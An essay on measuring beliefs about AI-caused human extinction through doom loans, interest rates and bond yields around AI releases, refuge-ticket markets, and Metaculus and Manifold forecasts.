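Under the 2017 announcement, one of Caplan's readers described an older bet with a different structure. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human values and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he puts the chance of that outcome below 1 percent. He could put it that low because he thinks such an AI would almost certainly destroy the world, or because he thinks nobody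 will build one.

The four loans in the table are very little evidence. One man took three of them and another took the fourth. Both were already known for their pessimism, so the loans can't show how common their view is, and their willingness to borrow on these terms doesn't make either of them more likely to be right. A reader commented on Caplan's first announcement that a sum so small next to thirteen years of income isn't a costly way to signal sincerity. That seems right for $100 and $250. The €10,000 loan would be a real sacrifice for most people, but its borrower and lender both had other reasons for agreeing to it.

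### Default and collateral

A pessimist who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment. This is a lender's first worry, and the people with the strongest beliefs may be the worst borrowers. One of Caplan's readers predicted that he would revise his opinion of Yudkowsky's creditworthiness as the years passed and the danger from AI became clearer. Another thought the main question was whether both sides, or their estates, would remember the bet and bother to settle it in 2030.

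Default also distorts what the loan reveals about the borrower. If she expects to repay only with probability s even if the world survives, the threshold becomes

p > 1 − L(1 + r)^T/(sR).

On the 2017 terms with r at 2 percent, a borrower who thought she had a 20 percent chance of never repaying would gain at any probability of doom above 19 percent, rather than 35 percent. If she put that chance at 36 percent, she would gain even if she were certain that the world would survive. So would someone who expects to die before 2030 and doesn't care what happens to her heirs. Caplan's contract passes the debt to Yudkowsky's main heir, but only if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

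In the discussion of Grilo's loan, one commenter argued that a true pessimist would be irrational not to spend everything, since a few years of bad reputation hardly matter if the world is almost certainly doomed and the money might help to save it. Colbourn disagreed. He put the probability of doom at perhaps 60 percent and said he would honour the debt even at 90 percent, because sacrificing shared trust for short-term gain was the attitude that had created the danger. He also valued his reputation more than the sums involved. Grilo found this convincing enough to expect 90 percent of the benefit of full repayment, but he had private information about Colbourn's finances that a stranger would have lacked.

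Lenders usually guard against default by requiring collateral, but money works badly as collateral here. If Colbourn had placed €20,000 with a third party to guarantee repayment of the €10,000, he would have had €10,000 less to use and would not have been better off at any point before the end. A commenter told him that he would do better to give the €10,000 to PauseAI directly. Colbourn replied that he thought there was about a 50 percent chance of surviving the next five years, so he planned to keep roughly half his money anyway. That would make the deposit less of a burden, but it doesn't explain what he would gain from making it.

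A house is better collateral because the borrower can keep living in it while using the money, as a reader of Econlib pointed out in 2012. Colbourn offered his rental house as security but heard secondhand that a lawyer thought the contract would probably be unenforceable. Automated contracts holding cryptocurrency were another option, but they would have required collateral worth far more than the debt, in case prices fell. The arrangement with bruce uses a deed promising a conditional gift, and bruce published a template for others to copy, with a warning that it doesn't guarantee enforcement.

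Borrowers can also repay in instalments out of later earnings, which lets them spend the whole loan immediately. This keeps the loan worthwhile for the pessimist but increases the lender's risk.

### Cheaper loans, better uses and publicity

Several commenters told Colbourn that he had made a bad deal whatever he believed. One calculated that he could borrow €10,000 elsewhere, give it to PauseAI and repay about €15,000. Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at around 10 percent, but the rate might rise above 15 percent. At a steady 10 percent he would have owed about €14,200 in January 2028. He agreed to repay Grilo nearly €6,000 more than that, plus inflation, if the world survives.

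Colbourn said his main motive was to show publicly how seriously he took the danger, and he thought a larger sum would attract more attention than Caplan's $100. He had hoped to bet against someone who wanted AI to develop faster, rather than a fellow member of the effective altruism movement. He would count the deal a success if the publicity made even one more person take the risk as seriously as he did. One commenter objected that bets like this look like statements of belief but are actually marketing, and another objected that they make all bets less informative. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money, but an observer can't tell how much of the extra interest he agreed to pay reflects his belief and how much he was paying for publicity.

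A donation can also do more good at one time than at another. Colbourn said that a sum given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth far more than twice that sum in 2028. On that view, the loan is worth taking even if the probability of doom is zero, because one euro now does more good than the two he repays later. Grilo, too, bet to raise money for a cause, in his case animal welfare, rather than to prove a point about AI. He estimated that the bet would add $8,720 to his donations.

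The distortion usually goes in the opposite direction for a borrower who wants the money for herself. Someone who already lives comfortably may enjoy a few hundred extra dollars but have no good use for tens of thousands in the next three years. If an extra dollar now is worth only half as much to her as the formula assumes, the threshold on the 2017 terms rises from 35 to 68 percent. A pessimist who puts the chance of doom by 2030 at 60 percent would then turn the loan down, and an observer using the simple formula would conclude that she put it below 35 percent.

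### The wrong date and the rich future

A borrower who is right about extinction still loses if it comes after the repayment date. If the world ends in 2032, for example, Yudkowsky will already have paid Caplan. A forecaster who gives extinction a probability of 80 percent by 2100 but only 10 percent by 2030 should refuse the 2017 terms if the interest rate is 2 percent. Her refusal would not be evidence that her probability for 2100 is lower than 80 percent. Colbourn said he would have preferred a five-year term and accepted the end of 2027 only to get the first bet of this kind made. According to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for extinction was a little after January 2028, so he expected to lose slightly on the money alone.

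A very good future causes the opposite problem. If AI makes everyone rich, the borrower will hardly notice the repayment, so the loan also attracts people who don't fear extinction. *Loans are bets on doom* uses the word doom for both outcomes, because money is no longer useful in either. Elon Musk predicts that within a decade or two AI will create such abundance that nobody will need to save for old age, a claim Schrager (2026) disputes in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*. Someone who agreed with Musk would have the same reason to borrow as someone who expected everyone to die.

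Colbourn's loan is hard to interpret partly for this reason. He expected his investments, which included start-ups and cryptocurrency, to more than double by the due date if the world survived. A borrower who expects that can invest the €10,000, repay the €20,000 and keep what is left, so his threshold is zero. One commenter said such a person is betting on high returns to capital, not really on doom.

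One possible repair is to fix the repayment in shares instead of money, so that nobody has to guess the return on investment. bruce's post lists this as an option for future deals, with units of the S&P 500 index of large American companies replacing cash. Suppose the pessimist receives the price of 100 units today and owes 150 units later. Her break-even probability of extinction is 1 − 100/150, or 33 percent, whatever the market does, as long as she values a unit now and a unit later equally. But money might still matter much less to her in a rich world, in which case she would gain from the loan at a lower probability.

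Other bets on AI need no prepayment because they concern events that leave people alive to pay. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of one agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others will win $240,000 if US output per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, at any time up to the end of 2033. Otherwise they will pay $60,000 to the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The parties put up no collateral and rely on each other's reputations. The odds imply a probability of 20 percent, but MacAskill's side would collect its winnings in an unusually rich economy. If a dollar were worth half as much to them then, they would need to think the probability was at least 33 percent to accept the bet. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan describes a $5,000 bet on whether AI will change the world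 economy dramatically by the end of 2044. Unlike the pessimist in a doom loan, Karnofsky wins whether the change is very good or very bad, which suits him because he is undecided about which to expect.

### Whether pessimists who don't borrow are insincere

In his 2026 post, Caplan treats the rarity of doom loans as evidence that AI pessimists don't take their own view seriously. He has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, which he thinks a sincere pessimist obviously would do. If he is right, an organiser could judge pessimists' beliefs by their debts rather than their statements.

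A simple model shows how much a person should borrow if she assigns probability p to human extinction by a given date. She has $100,000 now and will earn another $100,000 after the date if the world survives. There is no interest, and each doubling of her spending, in either period, adds the same amount to her well-being. She does best to spend a fraction 1/(2 − p) of the $200,000 before the date. If p is zero, she spends half and borrows nothing. At 10 percent she borrows about $5,300, at 50 percent about $33,000 and at 90 percent about $82,000. Unless she is certain of extinction, she keeps some money for after the date, because she would need it if the world survived.

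So Caplan's argument has some force against a person who claims to be nearly certain of doom within a few years and still pays into a pension. It has almost none against the AI experts in the XPT, because at their median forecast of 0.02 percent for extinction from AI by 2030, the model gives a loan of about $10.

The model also requires someone willing to lend. Banks don't usually lend people much more than they can secure, and a pessimist who has sold everything she owns can spend the proceeds without borrowing. Colbourn is an awkward example for Caplan because he offered to take up to $250,000 on terms that most borrowers would refuse. Several people in the discussion of Grilo's loan offered to lend to him, one of them up to six figures. Colbourn said the obstacle was that it was hard to guarantee he would pay.

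The same reasoning could be applied to optimists. Someone certain of survival should be eager to lend at a real return of 20 percent a year, yet Caplan lent Colbourn only $250. That doesn't show that Caplan secretly fears extinction, because he may worry about default or not want the trouble of a large private loan. Pessimists may have equally ordinary reasons for their choices.

A person who thinks her actions could reduce the danger has another reason not to borrow for pleasure. She may prefer to work, save and keep her reputation, because those help only if the world survives, which is the outcome she is working for. Observers can then judge her sincerity by how she spends her time and what she donates, but can learn little about it from her debts.

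### An experiment with people who expected the end

The clearest evidence that paying people before a predicted doomsday can reveal their beliefs comes from a study of religious believers. Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, predicted that divine judgement would begin on 21 May 2011 and that those left behind would suffer until the world was destroyed in October. For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues recruited his followers outside his Bible study in the two weeks before 21 May. For comparison, they recruited Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a day of judgement but don't claim to know when it will be.

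Each participant chose between $5 now and a larger sum four weeks later, after the predicted date. The researchers showed them a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500 and asked them to circle every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 now. Coin tosses determined whether the choice would count. If it did, the researchers drew a ball. A participant who had circled that amount received a post-dated cheque for it, and anyone else received $5 at once. Because the ball set the amount of the cheque, participants could not increase it by overstating how much they would need to be paid to wait.

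The median Adventist was willing to wait for $7. Of the 23 followers of Camping in the analysis, 22 preferred $5 now to $500 later, and the other held out for $200. Assuming that the two groups were equally patient, the break-even formula gives the followers' minimum belief:

1 − 7/500 = 98.6 percent.

A wish to impress others can't explain the result, because the choices were private. Distrust of the cheques probably doesn't explain it either, since the Adventists accepted the same ones. The estimate may even be too low, because the strictest believers seem to have stayed away. About half of those approached declined after reading the consent form, and some refused because the task seemed like gambling or work on the Sabbath. Still, the sample was only 23 people, and the researchers could offer no more than $500, so the experiment can't show whether $50,000 would have tempted them.

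Augenblick and colleagues solved two problems that the private loans do not. They used the comparison group to estimate r. They also held the money themselves, and a follower gave up a later payment instead of promising to make one, so no participant could default. An organiser could offer AI forecasters the same kind of choice, with a trusted institution holding the funds.

The method works far less well when forecasters are not nearly certain of extinction. A forecaster who discounts the future at 5 percent a year and is sure the world will survive will accept about $122 in four years instead of $100 now. If she thinks the chance of extinction in that time is 1 percent, she will want $123, and at 10 percent, $135. But someone who has no fear of extinction and discounts at 7.8 percent will also want $135. Differences in patience over small sums can easily be larger than the gap between those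 two discount rates, since the median Adventist asked for 40 percent more to wait four weeks. A comparison group can correct for average impatience, but not for each forecaster's own.

Later dates make this worse. For a forecaster who discounts at 5 percent a year, a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2100 adds only 0.15 percentage points to the yearly interest she should demand, which is far too little to detect in one person's choices.

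## Reading beliefs from interest rates and refuge tickets

A risk too small to show in one person's loans might still show in a price that millions of savers set together, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. Savers already lend to governments for thirty years at a time, and anyone who doubted that humanity would last that long should want a higher return. An observer might therefore learn something about savers' fears from interest rates, without asking them. The economist Robin Hanson proposes creating a new price for this purpose by selling tickets to a refuge.

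### Why expected extinction raises interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) should rise if people expect AI to kill everyone. People who doubt they will survive have less reason to save, so they lend less and borrowers have to offer higher rates. Rates should also rise if people expect AI to make them rich, because they expect to have plenty later and would rather spend now.

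In the simplest model, one typical household stands for the whole economy, and the yearly real interest rate is

r = ρ + h + g/σ.

Here ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly probability of extinction and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The last term, σ, measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when the return changes. Chow and colleagues include h in ρ, but the effect of h is easier to follow if the two are separate. A saver collects only if humanity survives the year, which has probability 1 − h, so she needs a repayment 1/(1 − h) times as large. If h is 1 percent, she needs 1.0101 times as much, or about one extra percentage point of interest.

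Suppose impatience is 1 percent, σ is 1 and consumption grows by 1 percent a year. The real rate is then 2 percent, and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction raises it to 3 percent. That risk is large, adding up to 26 percent over thirty years. If there is no risk of extinction but AI raises growth to 30 percent a year, the rate is 31 percent.

Growth of 2 percent instead of 1 percent also gives a rate of 3 percent, so the rate alone can't distinguish extinction risk from faster expected growth. A low rate doesn't prove that people are confident of survival either, because uncertainty about growth makes cautious people save more, which lowers the rate. With σ at 1, a standard deviation of 14 percent in yearly growth lowers the rate by about one percentage point, enough to hide the effect of the 1 percent extinction risk.

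Share prices may not reveal whether investors expect extinction or growth. Extinction would make shares worthless, while growth should raise profits. But growth also raises the interest rate at which investors discount those profits, so Chow and colleagues conclude that growth could move share prices in either direction. The company that builds the decisive AI may also be privately owned, or a government may seize its profits.

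Fast growth might not raise interest rates. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth brings new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar can stay valuable however rich they become, so they still have a reason to save. Chow and colleagues accept this exception, and another for people who care only about how their spending compares with everyone else's. Extinction risk would raise the rate in both cases. Someone who knew that the economy worked in one of these ways could therefore read a high rate as a sign that people fear extinction, but nobody knows whether it does.

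### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

The argument depends on people saving less when they expect to die. Chow and colleagues collect studies of individuals that support this, including one in Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. But those people had heirs who could outlive them, so the studies are only indirect evidence of how people would save if they expected extinction.

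Fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) added measures of the perceived threat, based on opinion polls and the setting of the Doomsday Clock, to a standard equation for the American saving rate. In the working paper behind that article, *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1982) found a large and statistically significant effect in every test but did not consider the evidence conclusive.

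Slemrod's *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* then compared 20 rich countries, using Gallup surveys from 1981 to 1984. A 10 percent increase in the share of people who thought a world war was likely was associated with a net private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. That is a very large effect from a very small sample, and some other difference between the countries could explain it.

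Russett and Slemrod, in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, avoided comparing countries by using telephone surveys of Americans in April and October 1990. People who feared nuclear war more were less likely to be savers, even after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. (Chow and colleagues' 2023 draft gives this result with the wrong sign.)

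Together these studies make it plausible that fear of catastrophe reduces saving. They measured saving rather than interest rates, so they don't show that this fear raises rates. Many people also expected some of humanity to survive a nuclear war, and expecting to survive a disaster can lead people to save more, so that they have something left afterwards.

### Bond yields when AI companies release new models

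Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked the yields on US government bonds, the interest rates investors earn by buying them, from 30 trading days before each AI model release to 30 days after. Their first version covered models released in 2023 and 2024. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

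If a new AI model made investors expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction, yields should have risen. Instead they fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with randomly chosen dates. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, a change as extreme as the one within 15 trading days of a release would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. For the change within 30 trading days, the figure was 13 percent, so the evidence for a lasting fall is weaker.

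They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting site where people predict when general AI will arrive. Yields fell significantly around the 17 releases where the predicted date moved closer, but not around the 13 where it moved further away.

In a simple model like the one above, the average release would have lowered investors' yearly probability of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by 0.098 percentage points. In the same model, a fall of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly growth could also explain the change in interest rates. Over 30 releases, the reductions in probability add up to 2.9 points. A probability can't fall below zero, so unless other news kept raising it, investors would have had to start at 2.9 percent a year or more, or about 59 percent over thirty years. A starting probability that high is hard to believe,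 and Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations.

One of their tests compares the prices of ordinary and inflation-protected bonds due on the same date. Both would be worthless to their owners after extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction shouldn't alter the ratio of their prices. That ratio did change for long-dated bonds, so something else must explain at least part of the fall in yields. Like the interest rate itself, the test can't distinguish expectations of extinction from expectations of abundance.

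Several rival explanations fit a fall in yields:

- Maresca (2026), in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, describes an economy in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate drops to near zero. As Andrews and Farboodi explain the mechanism, AI may enrich people who own shares while the people whose saving sets bond prices gain little or become poorer.
- Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, challenge the view that falling yields are bad news about growth. They propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a US default, which counts somewhat against this.
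- Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. A general fear of extinction wouldn't obviously produce that difference.

Theory doesn't settle even the direction of the effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents an earlier model in which a household's wealth when the technology arrives determines its share of AI labour. In that model, competition for wealth raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without it.

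### What current rates can rule out

Real interest rates are high by recent standards. Ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.91 percent on 2 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The yield on the thirty-year equivalent averaged 2.58 percent in December 2025 (St. Louis Fed, *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, 2026) and was about 2.95 percent by 24 September 2026, a level that Kotok calls a generational rarity in *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026).

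Suppose the interest rate is 2.95 percent, again with impatience at 1 percent and σ at 1. If savers expect consumption to grow by 1 percent a year, the formula implies an extinction risk of 0.95 percent a year, or a 25 percent chance within thirty years. If they expect growth of 1.95 percent, the implied risk is zero. Nobody knows savers' expectations and impatience precisely enough to choose between those answers.

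The recent rise also has more ordinary explanations that don't involve fear of extinction. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) links it to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports a JPMorgan strategist's suggestion that investors may expect an AI productivity boom. *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) blames government deficits, because long-term yields hardly moved in the November week when AI shares fell sharply, though one week is weak evidence.

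Chow and colleagues reply that if markets expected transformative AI, its effect on rates would outweigh all other influences. But in their own data, differences in expected growth explained only about 1 percent of the variation in real rates across 89 countries, although they explained over 20 percent in a smaller sample of countries with inflation-linked bonds. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin agreed that borrowing by AI companies is probably raising rates already. He uses rates only to rule out extreme scenarios in the near future.

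The reply works for extreme scenarios. If savers in general thought there was a 50 percent chance of extinction within ten years, the ten-year rate would be about seven percentage points higher. A rate of 2.91 percent makes it very unlikely that most of them think so. But the AI experts' median forecast in the XPT, a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, would add only about 0.04 points. In November 2026, the ordinary thirty-year yield fell by more than four times that in six trading days, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). So even if every saver shared the experts' forecast, no one could detect it in the rate.

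### Whose beliefs the rate reflects

Few bond traders need to predict what the world will be like in thirty years, and those whose trades set the price may know little about AI. Chow and colleagues answer that households can be short-sighted as long as financial markets are not. In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish add that if markets underestimate AI, people who know better can profit by betting that rates will rise.

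Such a bet can pay off before any extinction. At a real interest rate of 3 percent, a bond that pays $100 in thirty years costs about $41. If the rate jumps to 4 percent, its price falls to about $31. A trader who borrows the bond, sells it and buys it back after the jump makes about $10.

But she profits only if other traders come to share her fear while there is still time to spend the money. If she expects extinction to arrive without warning, the bet is worth nothing to her, however sure she is. She could take out a doom loan instead, but lenders limit how much she can borrow, so she can't move the market by herself.

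With σ at 1, each person's beliefs affect the rate in proportion to how much that person spends. If the people responsible for a tenth of all spending believe the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, and everyone else believes it is zero, the rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point. A small, well-informed group could therefore be right about extinction and barely change the rate.

### Tickets to a refuge

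Hanson proposes in *Refuge Markets* to auction, years ahead, tickets that admit the holder to a refuge on a particular date. People could then trade the tickets in subsidised markets, and the tickets would gain value as a disaster seemed closer. A trader wouldn't have to use her ticket, because she could sell it to someone more worried and spend the money before anything happened. *Bets on an Extreme Future* describes this as betting on how people will bet when they are closer to the event.

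If people want a ticket only for safety, its price is roughly

d × s × V.

Here d is the probability of a disaster around that date, s is how much a place in the refuge improves the holder's chance of surviving it, and V is what survival is worth to her in today's money. If d is 1 percent, s is 50 percent and V is $1 million, a ticket is worth $5,000. It is also worth $5,000 if d is 0.1 percent and V is $10 million, so no one can infer the probability from the price without knowing V.

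In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson notes that the price also depends on interest rates, general wealth, the supply of places, and the risks that a holder can't arrive in time or that the managers refuse to honour her ticket. He suggests pairing each refuge with a holiday resort and letting people trade tickets for one against tickets for the other. Interest rates and wealth should affect both prices in roughly the same way, so their ratio would depend more on the danger.

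Tickets could also be valid only after a warning sign, such as the United States and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of that and a stay at the resort is worth $500, so a resort ticket is worth $10. If the break would have a 5 percent chance of leading to war, and a place in the refuge would then be worth $1 million, a refuge ticket is worth $1,000. One refuge ticket trades for 100 resort tickets, whatever the chance of the break. If the ratio rose to 200, an observer could reasonably conclude that people now thought war twice as likely to follow. She still couldn't tell whether the probability had gone from 5 to 10 percent or from 1 to 2 percent without knowing what a place was worth.

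For an event with no survivors, s is zero and the ticket is worthless. The price can even fall as extinction becomes more likely. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster that kills everyone outside the refuge, and a 90 percent chance that the people inside would survive it. With V at $1 million, a ticket is worth $9,000 and the probability of extinction is 0.1 percent. If people then learn that those inside would have only a 10 percent chance of surviving, the ticket drops to $1,000, while the probability of extinction rises to 0.9 percent.

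The size of this distortion depends on the threat. A sealed refuge might well outlast a pandemic, but an AI trying to kill everyone could search for refuges and destroy them. The tickets could still cover part of the XPT's extinction question, which counts a fall below 5,000 people as extinction. If everyone died except 1,000 people in a refuge, that would count, and the refuge's tickets would have been worth buying.

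Nobody appears to have run such a market. An organiser would first need a working refuge, money to maintain it for years, and buyers who trusted the managers to let them in during a catastrophe.

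## Asking about smaller catastrophes and conditional outcomes

An organiser can ask about a disaster that would leave people alive to pay and be paid. She then multiplies the answer by the chance that such a disaster would go on to end humanity:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction given catastrophe).

A question about a catastrophe can act as a proxy question, which replaces extinction with a lesser or earlier event that someone can score. The probability of extinction equals the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the probability that a catastrophe leads to extinction, provided that every extinction would also count as a catastrophe. Someone still has to judge the second probability, but two forecasters who disagree about extinction can now see which probability they disagree about.

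### What the XPT medians imply

The last column below shows the XPT's median forecasts of extinction, as Hadshar reports them, divided by its median forecasts of catastrophe (the death of more than 10 percent of humans).

| Cause and group, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Implied chance of extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
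| Nuclear war, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts' median probability of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups' medians for an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of 5.6, and their implied probabilities that such a catastrophe ends in extinction differ by a factor of only 1.4. So they mostly disagree about whether AI will kill hundreds of millions of people, and someone could score their forecasts on that question.

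Superforecasters rate a nuclear catastrophe as almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but they rate extinction from AI as five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. The same division explains why, since it shows that they expect nearly any nuclear war to leave survivors.

These ratios are rough, because dividing one median by another doesn't generally give the median of the individual ratios. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1, 2 and 10 percent, and the chance that it leads to extinction at 50, 5 and 2 percent. Their probabilities of extinction are then 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 percent. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe gives 10 percent, twice their median estimate of 5 percent for that step. An organiser who has the individual answers should calculate each person's ratio first and then take the median.

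The ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk for one date also can't be used for another. The superforecasters' medians for AI imply a 1 percent chance that a catastrophe by 2030 would mean extinction, 4 percent for one by 2050, and 18 percent for one by 2100. Applying the 18 percent to their median for a catastrophe by 2030 would overstate their median for extinction by that year about eighteenfold.

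### Extinction without a survivable catastrophe first

An AI that killed everyone in a week would satisfy the XPT's definition of a catastrophe, so multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the probability of extinction given a catastrophe would still account for it. But nobody would be left to collect a payment for forecasting the catastrophe. A commenter on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* thought that in most cases where AI killed that many people, it would kill everyone.

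Let c be a forecaster's probability of a catastrophe, including extinction, and let e be her probability of extinction. Under a Brier prize, she can collect only if humanity survives, so her best report is

(c − e)/(1 − e).

A prize for forecasting catastrophe can be paid only if humanity survives, so it rewards people for reporting the probability of catastrophe given survival. For someone who shares the AI experts' median forecasts of 12 percent for catastrophe and 3 percent for extinction, that probability is 9.3 percent. For someone who puts catastrophe at 50 percent and extinction at 45, it is 9.1 percent. The second person thinks extinction is fifteen times as likely as the first does, but the prize gives her a reason to report a slightly lower number.

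The organiser could reword the question to count only catastrophes that leave, say, a million survivors. That would make clear what she is paying for, but she would have to add a separate estimate for sudden extinction, which no prize can reward.

### How far the prize reaches

It is hard to pay people for accurate forecasts even of a catastrophe they could survive, because the wait is long and a disaster may change what money is worth. Suppose a forecaster thinks such a catastrophe has a 12 percent chance of happening, and a dollar would be worth half as much to her if it did. She then does best by reporting about 6 percent.

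It is even harder to elicit an honest forecast of the chance that a catastrophe leads to extinction. The question is void if no catastrophe happens. If one does, a prize can be paid only if people survive, so forecasters again have an incentive to answer zero.

The organiser can reduce the part of the forecast that can't be rewarded by splitting the path to extinction into steps. She might ask for the chance that a catastrophe killing 10 percent of people goes on to kill half, and then the chance that one killing half goes on to kill 95 percent. Survivors could settle each question. But major catastrophes are so rare that most of these questions would be void, and forecasters still couldn't be paid for accuracy on the last step to extinction.

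### Metaculus's linked questions

Metaculus has a chain of such questions. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) asks about a fall within any five-year period. Further questions ask whether AI would cause such a fall, and whether an AI catastrophe would cut the population by 95 percent or more. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post by the creator of the series, explains that the last question allows up to 25 years for the larger fall. A 95 percent fall would leave about 400 million people, so Metaculus could in principle score that question too.

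The forecasts have changed a lot. The table's October 2024 figures come from Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, and its early 2025 figures come from *Probability of AI-caused disaster*. The last column combines an August 2025 forecast for the 95 percent fall with October forecasts for the other two questions.

| Question | October 2024 | Early 2025 | August–October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls at least 10% by 2100 | 30% | 33% | 33% |
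| AI is the cause, given such a fall | 37% | 40% | 27% |
| Population falls at least 95%, given an AI catastrophe | 68% | 50% | 22% |
| All three multiplied | 7.5% | 6.6% | 2.0% |

Forecasters barely changed their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe. Most of the fall in the product comes from the question about how bad an AI catastrophe would be, where the median dropped to a third of its earlier value. In December 2024, Metaculus showed a median of 45 percent for that question, with the middle half of forecasts between 13 and 86 percent. When forecasts are that spread out, a few people can move the median a long way. The median had fallen by 23 points in about two months, while the number of forecasters rose only from 226 to 241.

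To estimate the chance of extinction, the organiser also needs the chance that it would follow a fall in population to 400 million. In October 2025, 44 forecasters gave a 22 percent chance of extinction within 20 years of such a fall from any cause. Multiplying the chance that AI causes such a fall by 22 percent gives about 0.4 percent for extinction from AI.

Metaculus also asks about extinction directly, and the answers are hard to reconcile. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) stood at 1 percent in October 2025, with 1,800 forecasters. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) stood at 2 percent, with 76. The two forecasts are consistent only if forecasters expect humanity to survive most AI catastrophes that leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. A simpler explanation is that different people answered the two questions.

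The estimate also depends on how Metaculus combines forecasts. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports that the linked questions once implied a 12.16 percent chance of a 95 percent fall in population by 2100 using the ordinary community forecast, but 3.66 percent when Metaculus gave more weight to people with good records. Those records come from questions that have resolved, so they are weak evidence of who is better at judging the worst disasters.

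Metaculus rewards accuracy with points, and one forecaster half-jokingly said the best strategy on the direct question about extinction is to enter the lowest probability allowed. A commenter replied in the discussion of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* that there was about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a given forecaster would be alive in 2100, that Metaculus would still be running, and that she would still care about the points. On that estimate, even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the points. The temptation to enter a low probability is stronger for questions about extinction by 2030, because a forecaster can expect to enjoy those points.

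### Markets on human extinction

By June 2026, 814 traders on Manifold, which uses play money called mana, had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2100 at 14 percent, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. As with any bet on extinction, no winner could ever collect.

Betting on survival isn't attractive either. A share that costs 86 mana and pays 100 in 2100 returns 0.2 percent a year. A trader who wants 3 percent a year would pay only about 11 mana for it, even if she were certain that humanity would survive, so she wouldn't bet against extinction until its price rose above 89 percent. Almost any price can persist because nobody gains much by correcting it.

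A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* calls markets like these mana-weighted polls, which seems right. Traders on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* found one way for a bet on extinction to pay. The question counts only biological humans, so people who had uploaded their minds to computers could collect. But this makes the price harder to interpret, because it partly depends on how likely traders think uploading is.

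Eliezer Yudkowsky designed a market to avoid the problem. Traders bet on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030, but the market returns everyone's mana at the start of 2027. Until then, a trader who buys at 13 percent and sells at 20 percent can use the profit elsewhere on the site. Like the holder of a refuge ticket, she can gain from rising fear without anyone dying. In early 2025 the price was 13 percent, while an ordinary market on the same event was at 5 percent. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* suggests that people who share Yudkowsky's views may be more likely to find his market, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the design.

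Betting real money raises other problems, even when winners could be paid. In March 2026, Polymarket, a large real-money site, removed a market on when someone would next detonate a nuclear weapon. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reports at least $650,000 in trading, while 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports nearly $1 million. Critics objected to betting on war and warned that people with secret military information could profit.

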